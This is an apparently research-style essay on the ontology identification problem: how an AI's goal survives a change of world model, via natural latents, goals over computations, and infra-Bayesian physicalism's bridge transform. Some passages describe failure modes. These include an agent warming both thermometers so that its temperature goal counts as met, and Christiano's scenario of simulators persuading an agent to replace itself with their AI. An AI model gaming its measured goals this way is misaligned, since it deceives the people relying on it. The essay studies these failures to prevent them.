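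The reader answered that such an AI could still work out, for any object, whether a human would call it a "company". This does translate the concept, but only into predicted human answers, and the example of the mass graves shows what can go wrong when an AI optimizes those. Another commenter doubted that there is a single correct translation. One could equally well say that a thermostat's goal is for its sensor, its room or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and the commenter thought humans might look like thermostats to a superintelligence.

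### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) found conditions under which a translation must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The models may use completely different latent variables to explain these predictions, and may disagree about everything else. In an ontological crisis, Alice can represent the agent before it revises its model, and Bob the same agent afterwards.

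A latent variable Λ satisfies the mediation condition if it explains everything the two observables have to do with each other. Once Λ is fixed, they are independent:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A latent variable Λ′ satisfies the redundancy condition if either observable alone is enough to work it out. There must be functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

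A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a "natural latent". The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately qualifies. The detailed state of either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, $X_1$ or $X_2$, gives a good estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, each state reveals almost nothing about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any redundant variable Λ′ is a function of any mediating variable Λ. This is because the information in Λ′ appears in both observables, and all the information the observables share has to pass through Λ.

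The approximate version uses entropy. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B carry about each other for someone who already knows C. Splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that $X_1$ would remove and a part that it wouldn't gives

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1)$$

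The last term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$. The term before it is at most $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$, because $X_1$ can carry information about Λ′ only through what it shares with $X_2$, apart from whatever $X_2$ fails to settle about Λ′. Together these give

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

If mediation and redundancy hold exactly, the right-hand side is zero and knowing Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell write the bound as $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$, where $\epsilon_{med}$ is the mediation error and $\epsilon_{red}$ is the larger of the two redundancy errors.

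A second theorem shows when Alice can be sure of a translation before she knows Bob's model. When both agents' latent variables mediate, Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition.

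### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times to produce $X_1$, then another 1,000 times to produce $X_2$. The bias exactly mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant variable is the median of $X_1$, which records whether heads or tails came up more often.

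The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These coins make up about 6% of the possibilities and contribute about one bit each, for an average of about 0.06 bits, which agrees with the calculated figure.

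The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two batches separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch contributes no error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

Now suppose an agent's goal is for the coin to favour heads, as measured by the first batch. It later stops thinking in terms of a "bias" and models the coin's shape, weight and motion instead. If the new model makes the same predictions about the two batches and fully explains why they resemble each other, its latent variables must settle which side the coin favours to within 0.12 bits. The agent can find the answer without interpreting those variables. For each value λ, it asks the new model to predict $X_1$ and evaluates the prediction:

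$$U_{\text{new}}(\lambda) = E[\,U(f_1(X_1)) \mid \Lambda = \lambda\,]$$

A goal that passes the redundancy condition is therefore defined in the new model, and determinate, since each policy has one value. The guarantee is much weaker for fine distinctions. If the goal were a bias between 0.500 and 0.501, a batch of 1,000 flips would be too small to show whether the coin met it, and the redundancy error would be large compared with the small initial uncertainty about whether it did.

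### What a valued thing would have to be like

The first theorem requires that the valued thing be redundant, meaning that at least two parts of the world each reveal it, and that the new model explain why those parts agree. The nursing robot example shows how much depends on the choice of observables.

| Patient | Sound | Camera image | Answers questions at noon | Answers questions at six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
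| Well | Calm | Calm | Yes | Yes |
| Distressed | Crying | Tears | Yes | Yes |
| Sedated | Calm | Calm | No | No |

If the observables are sound and image, they have only one piece of information in common, which is whether the patient seems distressed. No function of either one separates a well patient from a sedated one, so the theorem's guarantee covers only whether the patient appears calm. If $X_1$ is the sound together with the noon answers, and $X_2$ is the image together with the answers at six, each reveals which of the three conditions the patient is in. Any model that explains their agreement then has to distinguish being well from being sedated. But the designers could choose these observables only if they had already thought of sedation or something like it.

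The choice of observables also determines whether carbon-14 counts as diamond. Suppose $X_1$ is the hardness of one half of a crystal and $X_2$ is how the other half bends light. Both reveal whether the crystal is diamond but very little about its neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. If the observables include the mass of the atoms in each half, they distinguish the isotopes, and the designers have to specify which ones they want.

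Many valued things may not be redundant. A participant in the *Natural Latents* discussion on LessWrong pointed out that humans often care about things that typical sensor data is far from sufficient to determine. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, biased coins, dogs and trees as examples and rarely dealing with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Its proposed test cases include monogamy and consciousness. Even chairs may be difficult. One reader suggested that stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that a person can sit on them.

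Yudkowsky raised a related objection in reply to Wentworth's 2024 essay. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble human ones for things like electrons, but much less for concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand" and human values. Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use such a concept as humans do, but thought it might still need the human version to predict humans. This would be enough under the theorem, because the valued variable only has to be recoverable from the AI's model. The theorem would still need two observables that each reveal the variable, and nobody has yet shown what those would be for goodness.

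### When the conditions hold only roughly

Exact natural latents are very rare. If every combination of readings is possible, then $f_1(x_1)$ must equal $f_2(x_2)$ for every pair, so both functions are constant and the redundant variable contains no information. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) gives the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room, where one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the most that two observers can each work out alone and be certain to agree on. Wyner common information is the least that a variable must contain to explain all of their agreement. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal, which they aren't for most distributions.

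Small errors of this kind do little harm. Suppose each camera reports only whether a lamp is on, the lamp is on half the time, and the reports differ 1% of the time. The first report mediates exactly, and the second leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Any other variable that explains the agreement must then leave at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the first report.

Disagreement between the two agents' predictions is a more serious problem. Wentworth and Lorell gave a counterexample themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel receives a random message of a million bits and produces an output of the same length. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, but gives probability $2^{-50}$ to its being unrelated noise. Bob's probabilities are reversed. For Alice, the message itself is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth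 of a bit. For Bob, the input and output share almost no information, so an empty variable is a natural latent with a similarly tiny error. A difference of only about 50 bits of evidence between the agents therefore makes their natural latents differ by a million bits.

An agent that changes its theory after an experiment could be in this position. One reader doubted that this was a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists think about the brain. That is a reasonable defence of natural latents as an account of concepts, but it helps less when an agent's goal was about the shared message, because under its new model there is almost certainly no such message. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair that builds each latent variable by resampling the observables, but their general bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. In the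 *Natural Latents* discussion, they still acknowledged that the theorem isn't robust when the agents agree only approximately.

However, the agent can check whether its goal has survived. The first theorem needs only one distribution, so the agent can take $f_1$ and $f_2$ from its old model and calculate how well they agree under the new one. If the redundancy errors are still small, any mediating variable in the new model determines the valued thing. In the channel example the errors would be very large, so the agent would know that it had lost its goal, which is better than failing undetected, as in the sedated ward.

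### The observables need an ontology too

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ in Wentworth and Lorell's gas example have the same problem as the temperature-keeping agent's original utility function, although the example seems to suit that agent well. Their inputs, the observables, are the detailed states of two chunks of gas. For an agent that starts with classical physics, those states are arrangements of classical atoms, so switching to a quantum model leaves the functions without a domain.

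The designers could use two thermometer readings instead, which both theories can predict. The temperature is then a function of either reading, so the goal is now about percepts. If the agent puts one thermometer in warm water, the readings disagree and the redundancy check fails. If it puts both in warm water, the readings agree and the check succeeds, so the goal is satisfied even though the room is cold. Adding thermometers in places that are hard to reach would make this harder for the agent, but warming all of them would still count as success.

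## Making facts about computations the domain of the goal

A goal about programs avoids the weakness of the gas example, where the observables were arrangements of atoms. Whether a given program outputs 0 or 1 is a mathematical fact, and it stays the same if physicists replace atoms with quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel therefore define an agent's loss as a function

$$L(y, \alpha)$$

Here y specifies what every program outputs, and α specifies which facts about those outputs are manifest, meaning the state of the physical world determines them. Roughly, α records which programs the universe runs. Physical states don't appear in the function, but the agent still uses them to make predictions, and an operation that Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform turns those predictions into beliefs about α.

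### A domain with three programs

Suppose there are only three programs, and each outputs one bit. Program A checks whether a certain large number is prime. Program B checks whether White can force a win from a certain chess position. Program C simulates a patient for a day and outputs 1 if the patient is well at the end.

A computational universe y assigns an output to every program. For example, if the programs are A, B and C, and each outputs 0 or 1, then 011 means that A outputs 0 while B and C output 1. The set of all computational universes, Γ, then has 2³ = 8 members. Only one is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which, so it has to consider the others too.

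The manifest facts α are the set of computational universes compatible with the physical world. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of computational universes, and together they make up $2^\Gamma$. The world realizes a program if the program has the same output in every member of α. Suppose a hospital computer runs C and displays a 1. If C had a different output, the screen would look different, so α contains only universes in which C outputs 1.

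The universe y must be a member of α, because the physical world can't establish anything false about programs. If the hospital computer malfunctions and displays the wrong bit, it has run some other program. Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of pairs (y, α) with y in α. Each y belongs to 128 of the 256 sets, so elΓ has 8 × 128 = 1,024 members, and a loss function assigns a number to each.

Suppose the loss is 0 if the world realizes C with output 1, and 1 otherwise. If the correct universe is 011, some of the possibilities are:

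| α | What the physical world settles | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| {011} | The outputs of all three programs | 0 |
| {001, 011, 101, 111} | The output of C | 0 |
| {000, 001, 010, 011} | The output of A | 1 |
| {000, 011, 100, 111} | Only that B and C have the same output | 1 |
| Γ | Nothing | 1 |

If a machine compared the outputs of programs B and C and left no trace except that they matched, the world would realize neither program, but it would still determine that their outputs are equal. Kosoy and Appel allow for this kind of partial realization, so α can contain more information than a list of running programs.

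This loss function depends only on α, but others can also depend on y. An agent could prefer that White has a forced win even if nobody ever works it out. It would then assign different losses to (011, Γ) and (001, Γ), although the physical world is equally uninformative in both cases.

Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them. Kosoy told Filan that y can assign these programs outputs anyway, because the agent will never get evidence about those outputs. This doesn't harm the agent's predictions. A designer should still make sure that the loss doesn't depend on the assigned outputs, since these programs have no actual outputs.

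### Earlier goals about programs

The idea of giving an agent preferences about programs predates infra-Bayesian physicalism. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. It considers an AI whose decision algorithm S takes an input X, containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The most immediate consequence of returning Y is that every program that calls S with input X receives Y. An AI that cares how certain programs run can therefore choose its output to influence them.

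Its goal is a utility function $U(E_1, E_2, \ldots)$, where $E_i$ is the execution history of program $P_i$, a record of everything that happens as the program runs. The AI returns the Y that maximizes

$$\sum P_Y(E_1, E_2, \ldots)\, U(E_1, E_2, \ldots)$$

where $P_Y$ is the probability it assigns to those histories if S returns Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated the definition more formally, with a set of possible execution histories for each program.

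In one of Wei Dai's examples, the AI cares about a short program that starts it off with 100 dollars. If the program's input is "heads", the AI can give the 100 dollars away. If the input is "tails", a predictor adds 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the AI would have given the money away on heads. Suppose the predictor is accurate and the two inputs have equal weight. An AI that gives the money away ends with 0 dollars on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050. An AI that refuses has 100 dollars either way. Giving the money away is better because the utility function covers both runs of the program, including the one the AI isn't in.

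To include goals about the physical world, Wei Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. The utility function then has to identify diamonds or people in that program's execution history, which is the same difficulty AIXI has with diamonds. It also has to do this for every program the universe might turn out to be. Wei Dai called translating preferences faithfully a major open problem.

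Nothing in this proposal corresponds to α. Every program on the AI's list has an execution history, and the AI cares only about what that history contains, so its goal is roughly a function of y alone. Such a goal would not work for the three programs above. If C outputs 1, it does so whether or not anything in the universe ever runs it. An agent that wants well patients to exist, and not just a mathematical fact about a simulated one, needs a goal that depends on α.

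Kosoy's own earlier attempt, published under the name Squark, was *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). It defines utility over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, on the grounds that a sequence can encode any imaginable universe. Simpler sequences get more weight. The example is an agent that wants gliders, small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule. The designer chooses an encoding f between Game of Life histories and binary sequences. The utility function then rewards sequences in which many cells obey the rule and form gliders. The agent looks for instances of the game in whatever universe it finds itself in and tries to make gliders there, without assuming that it lives in the game itself.

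Kosoy argued in the post that the choice of f makes little difference, because replacing it with another encoding changes the weight of any history by a factor of at most about $2^K$, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that converts between the two. If K is 20, that factor is about a million. One commenter found this factor pretty large and suspected that most of the work was in defining f. Kosoy replied that the weights in ordinary prediction depend on the choice of programming language to a similar degree. The commenter pointed out that evidence limits the harm from a bad choice there, but can't correct a utility function in the same way. Kosoy answered that an encoding contrived to make the agent behave badly would be about as complicated as a programming language contrived to do the same. This makes it unlikely that someone would pick such an encoding by accident, but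 the goal still isn't fully specified until someone picks f.

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) then studied agents whose reward is not a function of what they observe, although they can estimate it through experiments that may have drawbacks. This removed the requirement that reward depend only on percepts, but did not yet define goals over computations.

### Why not translate physical states?

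Kosoy and Appel argue for their domain mainly by rejecting the alternatives. The obvious candidate is Φ, the set of physical states, but each hypothesis has its own Φ. A designer could repair this by requiring every hypothesis to include a map

$$\nu: \Phi \to \Phi_0$$

into a fixed ontology of value $\Phi_0$, whose states might describe the world in terms of paperclips. They reject ν because it has the same faults as a "bridge rule", which connects a theory of physics to an agent's sensors. They conclude that value should attach to the computations that physical processes carry out.

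A designer could get a domain from Φ by combining every hypothesis's Φ into one large set, as Kosoy and Appel do when they study mixtures of hypotheses. But this wouldn't determine what the goal should be, because someone would still have to assign a loss to every state of every physics the agent might consider, including theories that nobody has thought of. AIXI-atomic shows what can happen if the designer gives all the unfamiliar states the same value.

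The objection to ν starts from complexity. A theory of quantum fields doesn't directly predict what a camera will record, so an agent that predicts its own percepts also needs a rule for translating fields into pixels. The theory may be simple, but Kosoy told Filan that the rule is extremely complex. If the agent weights hypotheses by length, as AIXI does, 100 extra bits divide a hypothesis's weight by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

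The penalty on a map's length matters only when hypotheses need maps of different lengths, because otherwise it cancels out. Such differences do more harm in ν than in a bridge rule. A wrong bridge rule predicts the wrong pixels, so the agent eventually discards it, but two hypotheses that differ only in ν always predict the same pixels. If a faithful map takes 300 bits to write down and a distorted one takes 280, the agent gives the distorted map about a million times as much weight, and no observation can change this ratio.

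An adversary could also supply the shorter map. With bridge rules, the danger is a version of Christiano's scenario, in which a distant superintelligence simulates the agent. The simulators live in a simple hypothetical universe and write their results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. A rule for reading those spins is much shorter than one for reading a camera in our universe, so the agent becomes convinced that it is in the simulation. The simulators could then make it expect a wonderful result if it replaces itself with an AI they designed. To exploit ν, they would use their electrons to encode a description of our world in terms of paperclips, which could be extracted with a very short map.

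Kosoy told Filan that this scenario seems really weird but becomes more convincing the more one thinks about it. The agent would have to work out in some detail what beings in another universe want, so the scenario is mainly a concern for very capable agents. Kosoy and Appel say that under their theory the attacker's hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, though they don't say that such attacks would be impossible.

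Their remaining objection is that ν penalizes strange connections too little. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. The AI could consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until every pixel goes black, and that the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) then changes. A physicist would dismiss this, because a description of that one camera in terms of fundamental physics would be enormously long. For an agent whose hypotheses already refer to pixels, "every pixel is black" adds only a few bits to the description.

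Similarly, a hypothesis that contains ν already includes a concept of paperclips, so adding a rule that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red takes few extra bits. If the rule takes 20 bits, the agent gives the extended hypothesis about a millionth of the weight it gives ordinary physics. That could be enough to stop the agent from painting paperclips if it cares greatly about the consequences. Without ν, the hypothesis would have to describe red paperclips in terms of quantum fields, and its weight would be negligible.

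### Maps calculated from the model

These objections apply when each hypothesis supplies its own map. A designer could instead write a single procedure that calculates the map from the structure of whatever model the agent adopts, as de Blanc's method does. The map would then add nothing to the length of a hypothesis, and a hypothesis that gave special powers to red paperclips would have to describe them in its own physical terms. An adversary might still think of a universe whose structure makes the procedure calculate the wrong map, but that universe would gain no weight from having a short map.

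A commenter on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* proposed a procedure of this kind. The designer gives the agent's predictive programs access to a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life. Programs that make good use of the simulator can be shorter, so the agent will tend to favor them, and the designer can see where the game occurs in the world by looking at how these programs use the simulator. The commenter conceded that a program could include its own simulator with little added length, and that the available ways to discourage this had serious flaws.

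Kosoy had another way to keep the map out of the hypothesis. In *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015), the agent considers many maps at once. Apart from a term that its choices don't affect, it evaluates a policy by roughly

$$\sum_{h} 2^{-\ell(h)}\, E_T[\,U(h(x))\,]$$

Here T is the agent's theory of physics, and x is a binary sequence that encodes a universe in the way natural for T. Each h is a short, fast program that re-encodes x, and ℓ(h) is its length. If T and the utility function encode the Game of Life differently, one of these programs converts between them, and Kosoy expected its term to influence the agent's choices most. But the weights are part of the goal, so the agent values things more if they are simpler to decode. If a program 10 bits shorter than the right one turned an unrelated part of the world into gliders, the agent would count those gliders 1,024 times as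 much as the intended ones.

The bridge transform is also a single procedure, which converts every hypothesis into beliefs about elΓ, whatever Φ the hypothesis uses. The argument against ν is therefore a good reason not to let each hypothesis supply its own translation, but it doesn't rule out goals about translated physical states. The case for defining goals over computations depends on whether the bridge transform works better than procedures like de Blanc's, which is intractable for large ontologies and can leave ties between maps. Kosoy and Appel have not settled how much computation their procedure needs.

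### Is this the right ontology?

Kosoy's solution to the ontology identification problem is to assert that $2^\Gamma \times \Gamma$, the space of manifest facts and computational universes, is the correct ontology, and then to provide ways to translate goals from other ontologies into it. When a reader asked what Φ adds to the theory and how it is supposed to solve the problem, Kosoy answered that Φ isn't meant to solve it. Kosoy added that it might even be possible to reformulate the theory without Φ, although not without the bridge transform.

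Asserting that an ontology is correct changes the designer's task, though it doesn't prove the ontology correct. De Blanc's method requires a new translation of the goal for each new ontology, while Kosoy and Appel's requires the designer to translate it only once, from a familiar ontology of diamonds or people into programs. If the agent later replaces atoms with quantum fields, its beliefs about α may change, but the domain of L does not. The goal therefore stays defined whenever one Φ replaces another. The choice of programming language doesn't affect this, because any general-purpose language can express the same computations.

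Discovering that physics includes processes no program can carry out would be more serious. In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy and a critic discussed an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever finish, which no program can do. Kosoy held that only computable things exist at the fundamental level, and that an agent could always explain the artifact as a machine that gives the right answer whenever a proof exists. The critic replied that enough tests could rule out every simple explanation of that kind. The critic also wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built Kosoy's assumption into an AI, because the AI might be unable to reason its way out of the assumption if it was wrong.

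Kosoy thought that replacing informal reasoning with a fixed set of formal assumptions would always lose something. This exchange predates infra-Bayesian physicalism by years, but the critic's worry applies to it too. A loss function over programs can't directly express a preference about a process that no program can carry out. The domain could therefore fail, but that would take a much stranger discovery than quantum mechanics. The choice of domain also can't settle whether it is faithful to what people value, since they may value the physical things that carry out computations and not the computations themselves.

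### One domain for every agent

A fixed domain also lets us compare the goals of different agents. Suppose a nurse's goal is a function of what the nurse sees and does, and a robot's goal is a function of its camera images and motor commands. These functions have different domains, so we can't ask whether they are equal until somebody translates one into the other. If both goals are instead loss functions on elΓ, they are the same when they assign the same loss to every pair (y, α). This defines exactly what it means for an AI to share a person's goal, even if the two have completely different bodies and senses.

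Under this definition, two agents that each care only about their own experiences have different loss functions, because each function refers to that agent's own source code. This seems right, since two selfish agents can want incompatible things.

Kosoy told Filan that if an AI's idea of the truth is a prediction of its own percepts, it's unclear what it would mean for the AI to tell people the truth about the world. Facts about which programs are running, and what they output, could give the AI and people a shared subject. Kosoy also conjectured, but had not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree in a way that other agents need not. The conjecture is modeled on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which rational agents with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. Agents whose priors are about their own percepts don't strictly have the same prior, so the theorem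 doesn't cover them.

The shared domain solves only part of the pointers problem. Putting both goals on elΓ makes it clear what it would mean for them to match, but the nurse thinks about patients, so someone still has to translate the nurse's goal into a function of programs and their outputs.

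## How a hypothesis about physics determines which computations run

A universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Kosoy gave Filan this informal criterion, and the bridge transform formalizes it. The transform takes a physicalist hypothesis Θ, a joint belief about program outputs and the state of the physical world. It returns beliefs about the manifest facts α, which the agent needs to calculate its loss.

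By this criterion, the universe runs program C, the patient simulation, when a hospital computer displays C's output. If the computer is unplugged, the screen is dark whatever C outputs. If nothing else in the world depends on that output, the universe doesn't run C.

That condition is hard to meet for simple programs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later account of the theory, uses the example of 7 × 9. For the universe not to run this calculation, nobody can ever type it into a working calculator, do it in their head, or arrange 63 things in a 7 by 9 grid.

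An agent can use the same criterion to find itself in the world. Its source code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares the case where its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand with the case where it raises the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases under the hypothesis, the world runs the agent's program with the input "red room", so the agent will see one. The hypothesis therefore doesn't need a bridge rule to connect physics to the agent's sensors.

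### The definition

Kosoy and Appel represent beliefs by sets of distributions, as in the chimney example, but they use "contributions", which are distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. A hypothesis Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions on pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. At least one contribution in Θ must add up to 1. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution that gives no pair more weight than that one does. If losses are never negative, including these smaller contributions can't raise the worst-case loss.

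The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions on triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{supp}\,\theta \subseteq \text{el}\Gamma \times \Phi$$

$$\text{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\text{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s \times \text{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\theta \in \Theta \quad \text{for every function } s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$$

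The top line keeps the earlier requirement that y be in α. Every triple in the support ("Supp"), meaning the set of triples with non-zero weight, must meet this requirement.

The bottom line is a substitution test. Reading from the right, it takes θ through three steps:

1. Replace every computational universe y with s(y), and leave α and the physical state as they are.
2. Delete the weight of any triple whose new universe is not in α.
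3. Forget α.

What remains after the deletions must be a contribution that Θ already contains. This is because α is the set of computational universes that the physical world leaves open, so if α contains two universes, the agent should be able to swap one for the other without contradicting its beliefs about physics. The theory needs distributions that add up to less than 1 because of the deletions.

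The hospital computer shows how the test works. Suppose C is the only program, so that Γ = {0, 1}. The agent has no idea what C's output is, but it is sure that the screen shows it. Θ then contains the pairs (0, screen shows 0) and (1, screen shows 1), every mixture of them, and all smaller contributions. Two candidate triples for Br(Θ) are:

| Candidate | After replacing output 0 with 1 | Member of Br(Θ)? |
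|---|---|---|
| (0, {0}, screen shows 0) | Nothing is left, because 1 is not in {0} | Yes |
| (0, {0, 1}, screen shows 0) | (1, screen shows 0), which Θ rules out | No |

The physical world therefore can't leave C's output open, and the agent is certain that the universe runs C.

If the computer is unplugged, Θ contains (0, dark) and (1, dark) instead. The candidate (0, {0, 1}, dark) turns into (1, dark), which Θ contains, so it passes and the universe might not be running C. But (0, {0}, dark) also passes, so the universe might be running C. The transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel defend this restriction by arguing that a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on C. A revised transform removed the restriction in 2025.

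*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves that forgetting α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. The transform therefore adds beliefs about which programs run without changing any belief about physics or about the programs' outputs.

Kosoy and Appel say that they didn't originally arrive at the definition through the idea of swapping universes, and that they justify it mostly by its mathematical properties. This is reasonable, but other definitions might share many of those properties. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, nobody has yet found a list of desirable properties that only one transform satisfies. Until someone does, two designers could choose different transforms and disagree about which computations the same universe runs.

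### Why a single probability is not enough

When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would also work, Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because for an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis the transform implies that more or less all programs are always running.

The unplugged computer shows why. Suppose the agent gives each output of C a probability of 1/2. Θ now contains a single full distribution, with 1/2 on (0, dark) and 1/2 on (1, dark), along with the smaller contributions. If the universe isn't running C, α should be {0, 1} for both outputs. But a distribution with that α fails the substitution test, because replacing 0 with 1 moves all the weight to (1, dark), where Θ allows at most 1/2. The only full distribution that passes has α = {0} when the output is 0 and α = {1} when it is 1, so C counts as running even though the computer has no power.

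This is exact only for distributions that sum to 1. A contribution that has lost half its weight can pass with α = {0, 1}. For a program with N equally likely outputs, the weight on "not running" can be at most 1/N, which is very small for any program with a long output.

With Knightian uncertainty, Θ contains a distribution that assigns probability 1 to output 0, another that assigns probability 1 to output 1, and every distribution in between. The agent can then move all the probability from one output to the other without leaving Θ. In Kosoy's view, the question of whether the universe is running a program makes sense only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. If the agent is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

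The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own actions for a similar reason. It evaluates a policy by keeping only the contributions in which its program follows that policy. Suppose a single distribution gives probability 0.9 to lighting the stove and 0.1 to leaving it unlit, and the loss is 5 either way. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for lighting the stove and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for leaving it unlit, so the agent would leave it unlit just because it thought it was unlikely to do so. If Θ also contains distributions that give each action probability 1, both policies have the correct loss of 5.

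### One program and two physical states

A program's output often affects the physical world without determining it. Suppose the only physical fact in a hypothesis is whether a lamp is off (state a) or on (state b), and the probabilities depend on C's output as follows:

| Physical state | If C outputs 0 | If C outputs 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (lamp off) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b (lamp on) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
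| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total of the last column, 0.5, is the overlap of the two distributions. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are, and it equals 1 minus the overlap:

$$d_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.8 - 0.3| + |0.2 - 0.7|\right) = 0.5$$

If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about C's output, the highest probability that Br(Θ) gives to C being unrealized is $1 - d_{TV}$, or 0.5 here. The proof in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* constructs a contribution that reaches this figure. If C outputs 0, its weights are:

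| α | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1}: C is unrealized | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| {0}: C is realized | 0.5 | 0 |

The columns add up to 0.8 and 0.2, as the hypothesis requires for output 0. If the substitution test replaces 0 with 1, the bottom row disappears, because 1 is not in {0}. The top row then has output 1, with a weight of 0.3 on the lamp being off and 0.2 on its being on. Θ allows weights of up to 0.3 and 0.7, respectively, for that output, so the contribution passes.

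If a contribution's unrealized weight for "lamp off" were 0.4, replacing 0 with 1 would put 0.4 on a pair to which Θ gives at most 0.3. In any contribution, the unrealized weight for each physical state therefore can't exceed the smaller of that state's two probabilities, so the total unrealized weight can't exceed the overlap.

A fair coin can produce these probabilities. On heads, the hospital leaves its computer off, and the lamp comes on with probability 0.4 for unrelated reasons. On tails, the computer runs C and turns the lamp on if the output is 1. The lamp is on with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if C outputs 0, and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 if it outputs 1. The universe fails to run C only on heads, which agrees with the bound.

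A computer that always ran C but had a faulty lamp could produce the same probabilities. The bound would still be 0.5, because this hypothesis describes only the lamp. A finer state space that included the computer's circuits could reduce the bound.

If the agent's loss is 0 when C is realized and 1 when it isn't, its worst-case expected loss is 0.5. This worst-case loss would be 0 if the lamp always showed C's output and 1 if the lamp didn't depend on C.

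### The value of a policy

An agent normally considers many hypotheses, each with its own physical state space. Kosoy and Appel give each hypothesis $\Theta_i$ a prior probability ζ(i). They apply the bridge transform to each one separately, forget the physical states, and average the results:

$$\text{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) = \sum_i \zeta(i)\,\text{pr}_{\text{el}\Gamma}\,\text{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

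The loss of a policy π is the worst case over the members of this set that are consistent with π:

$$L_{pol}(\pi) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{(y,\alpha)} \theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

A member is consistent with π if it gives weight only to pairs (y, α) in which the agent's program acts as π prescribes. It has to do this only for histories that could be real memories, meaning the universe also ran the program at every earlier step. Kosoy told Filan that without this exception, an agent would have to take responsibility for simulations that start it with false memories. It could then never rely on its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel describe this part of the theory as tentative.

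The hypotheses, the prior and the loss function together determine exactly one value for each policy, so the goal is mathematically well defined. But two agents with the same loss function can disagree about a policy's value if their hypotheses connect programs to physics differently.

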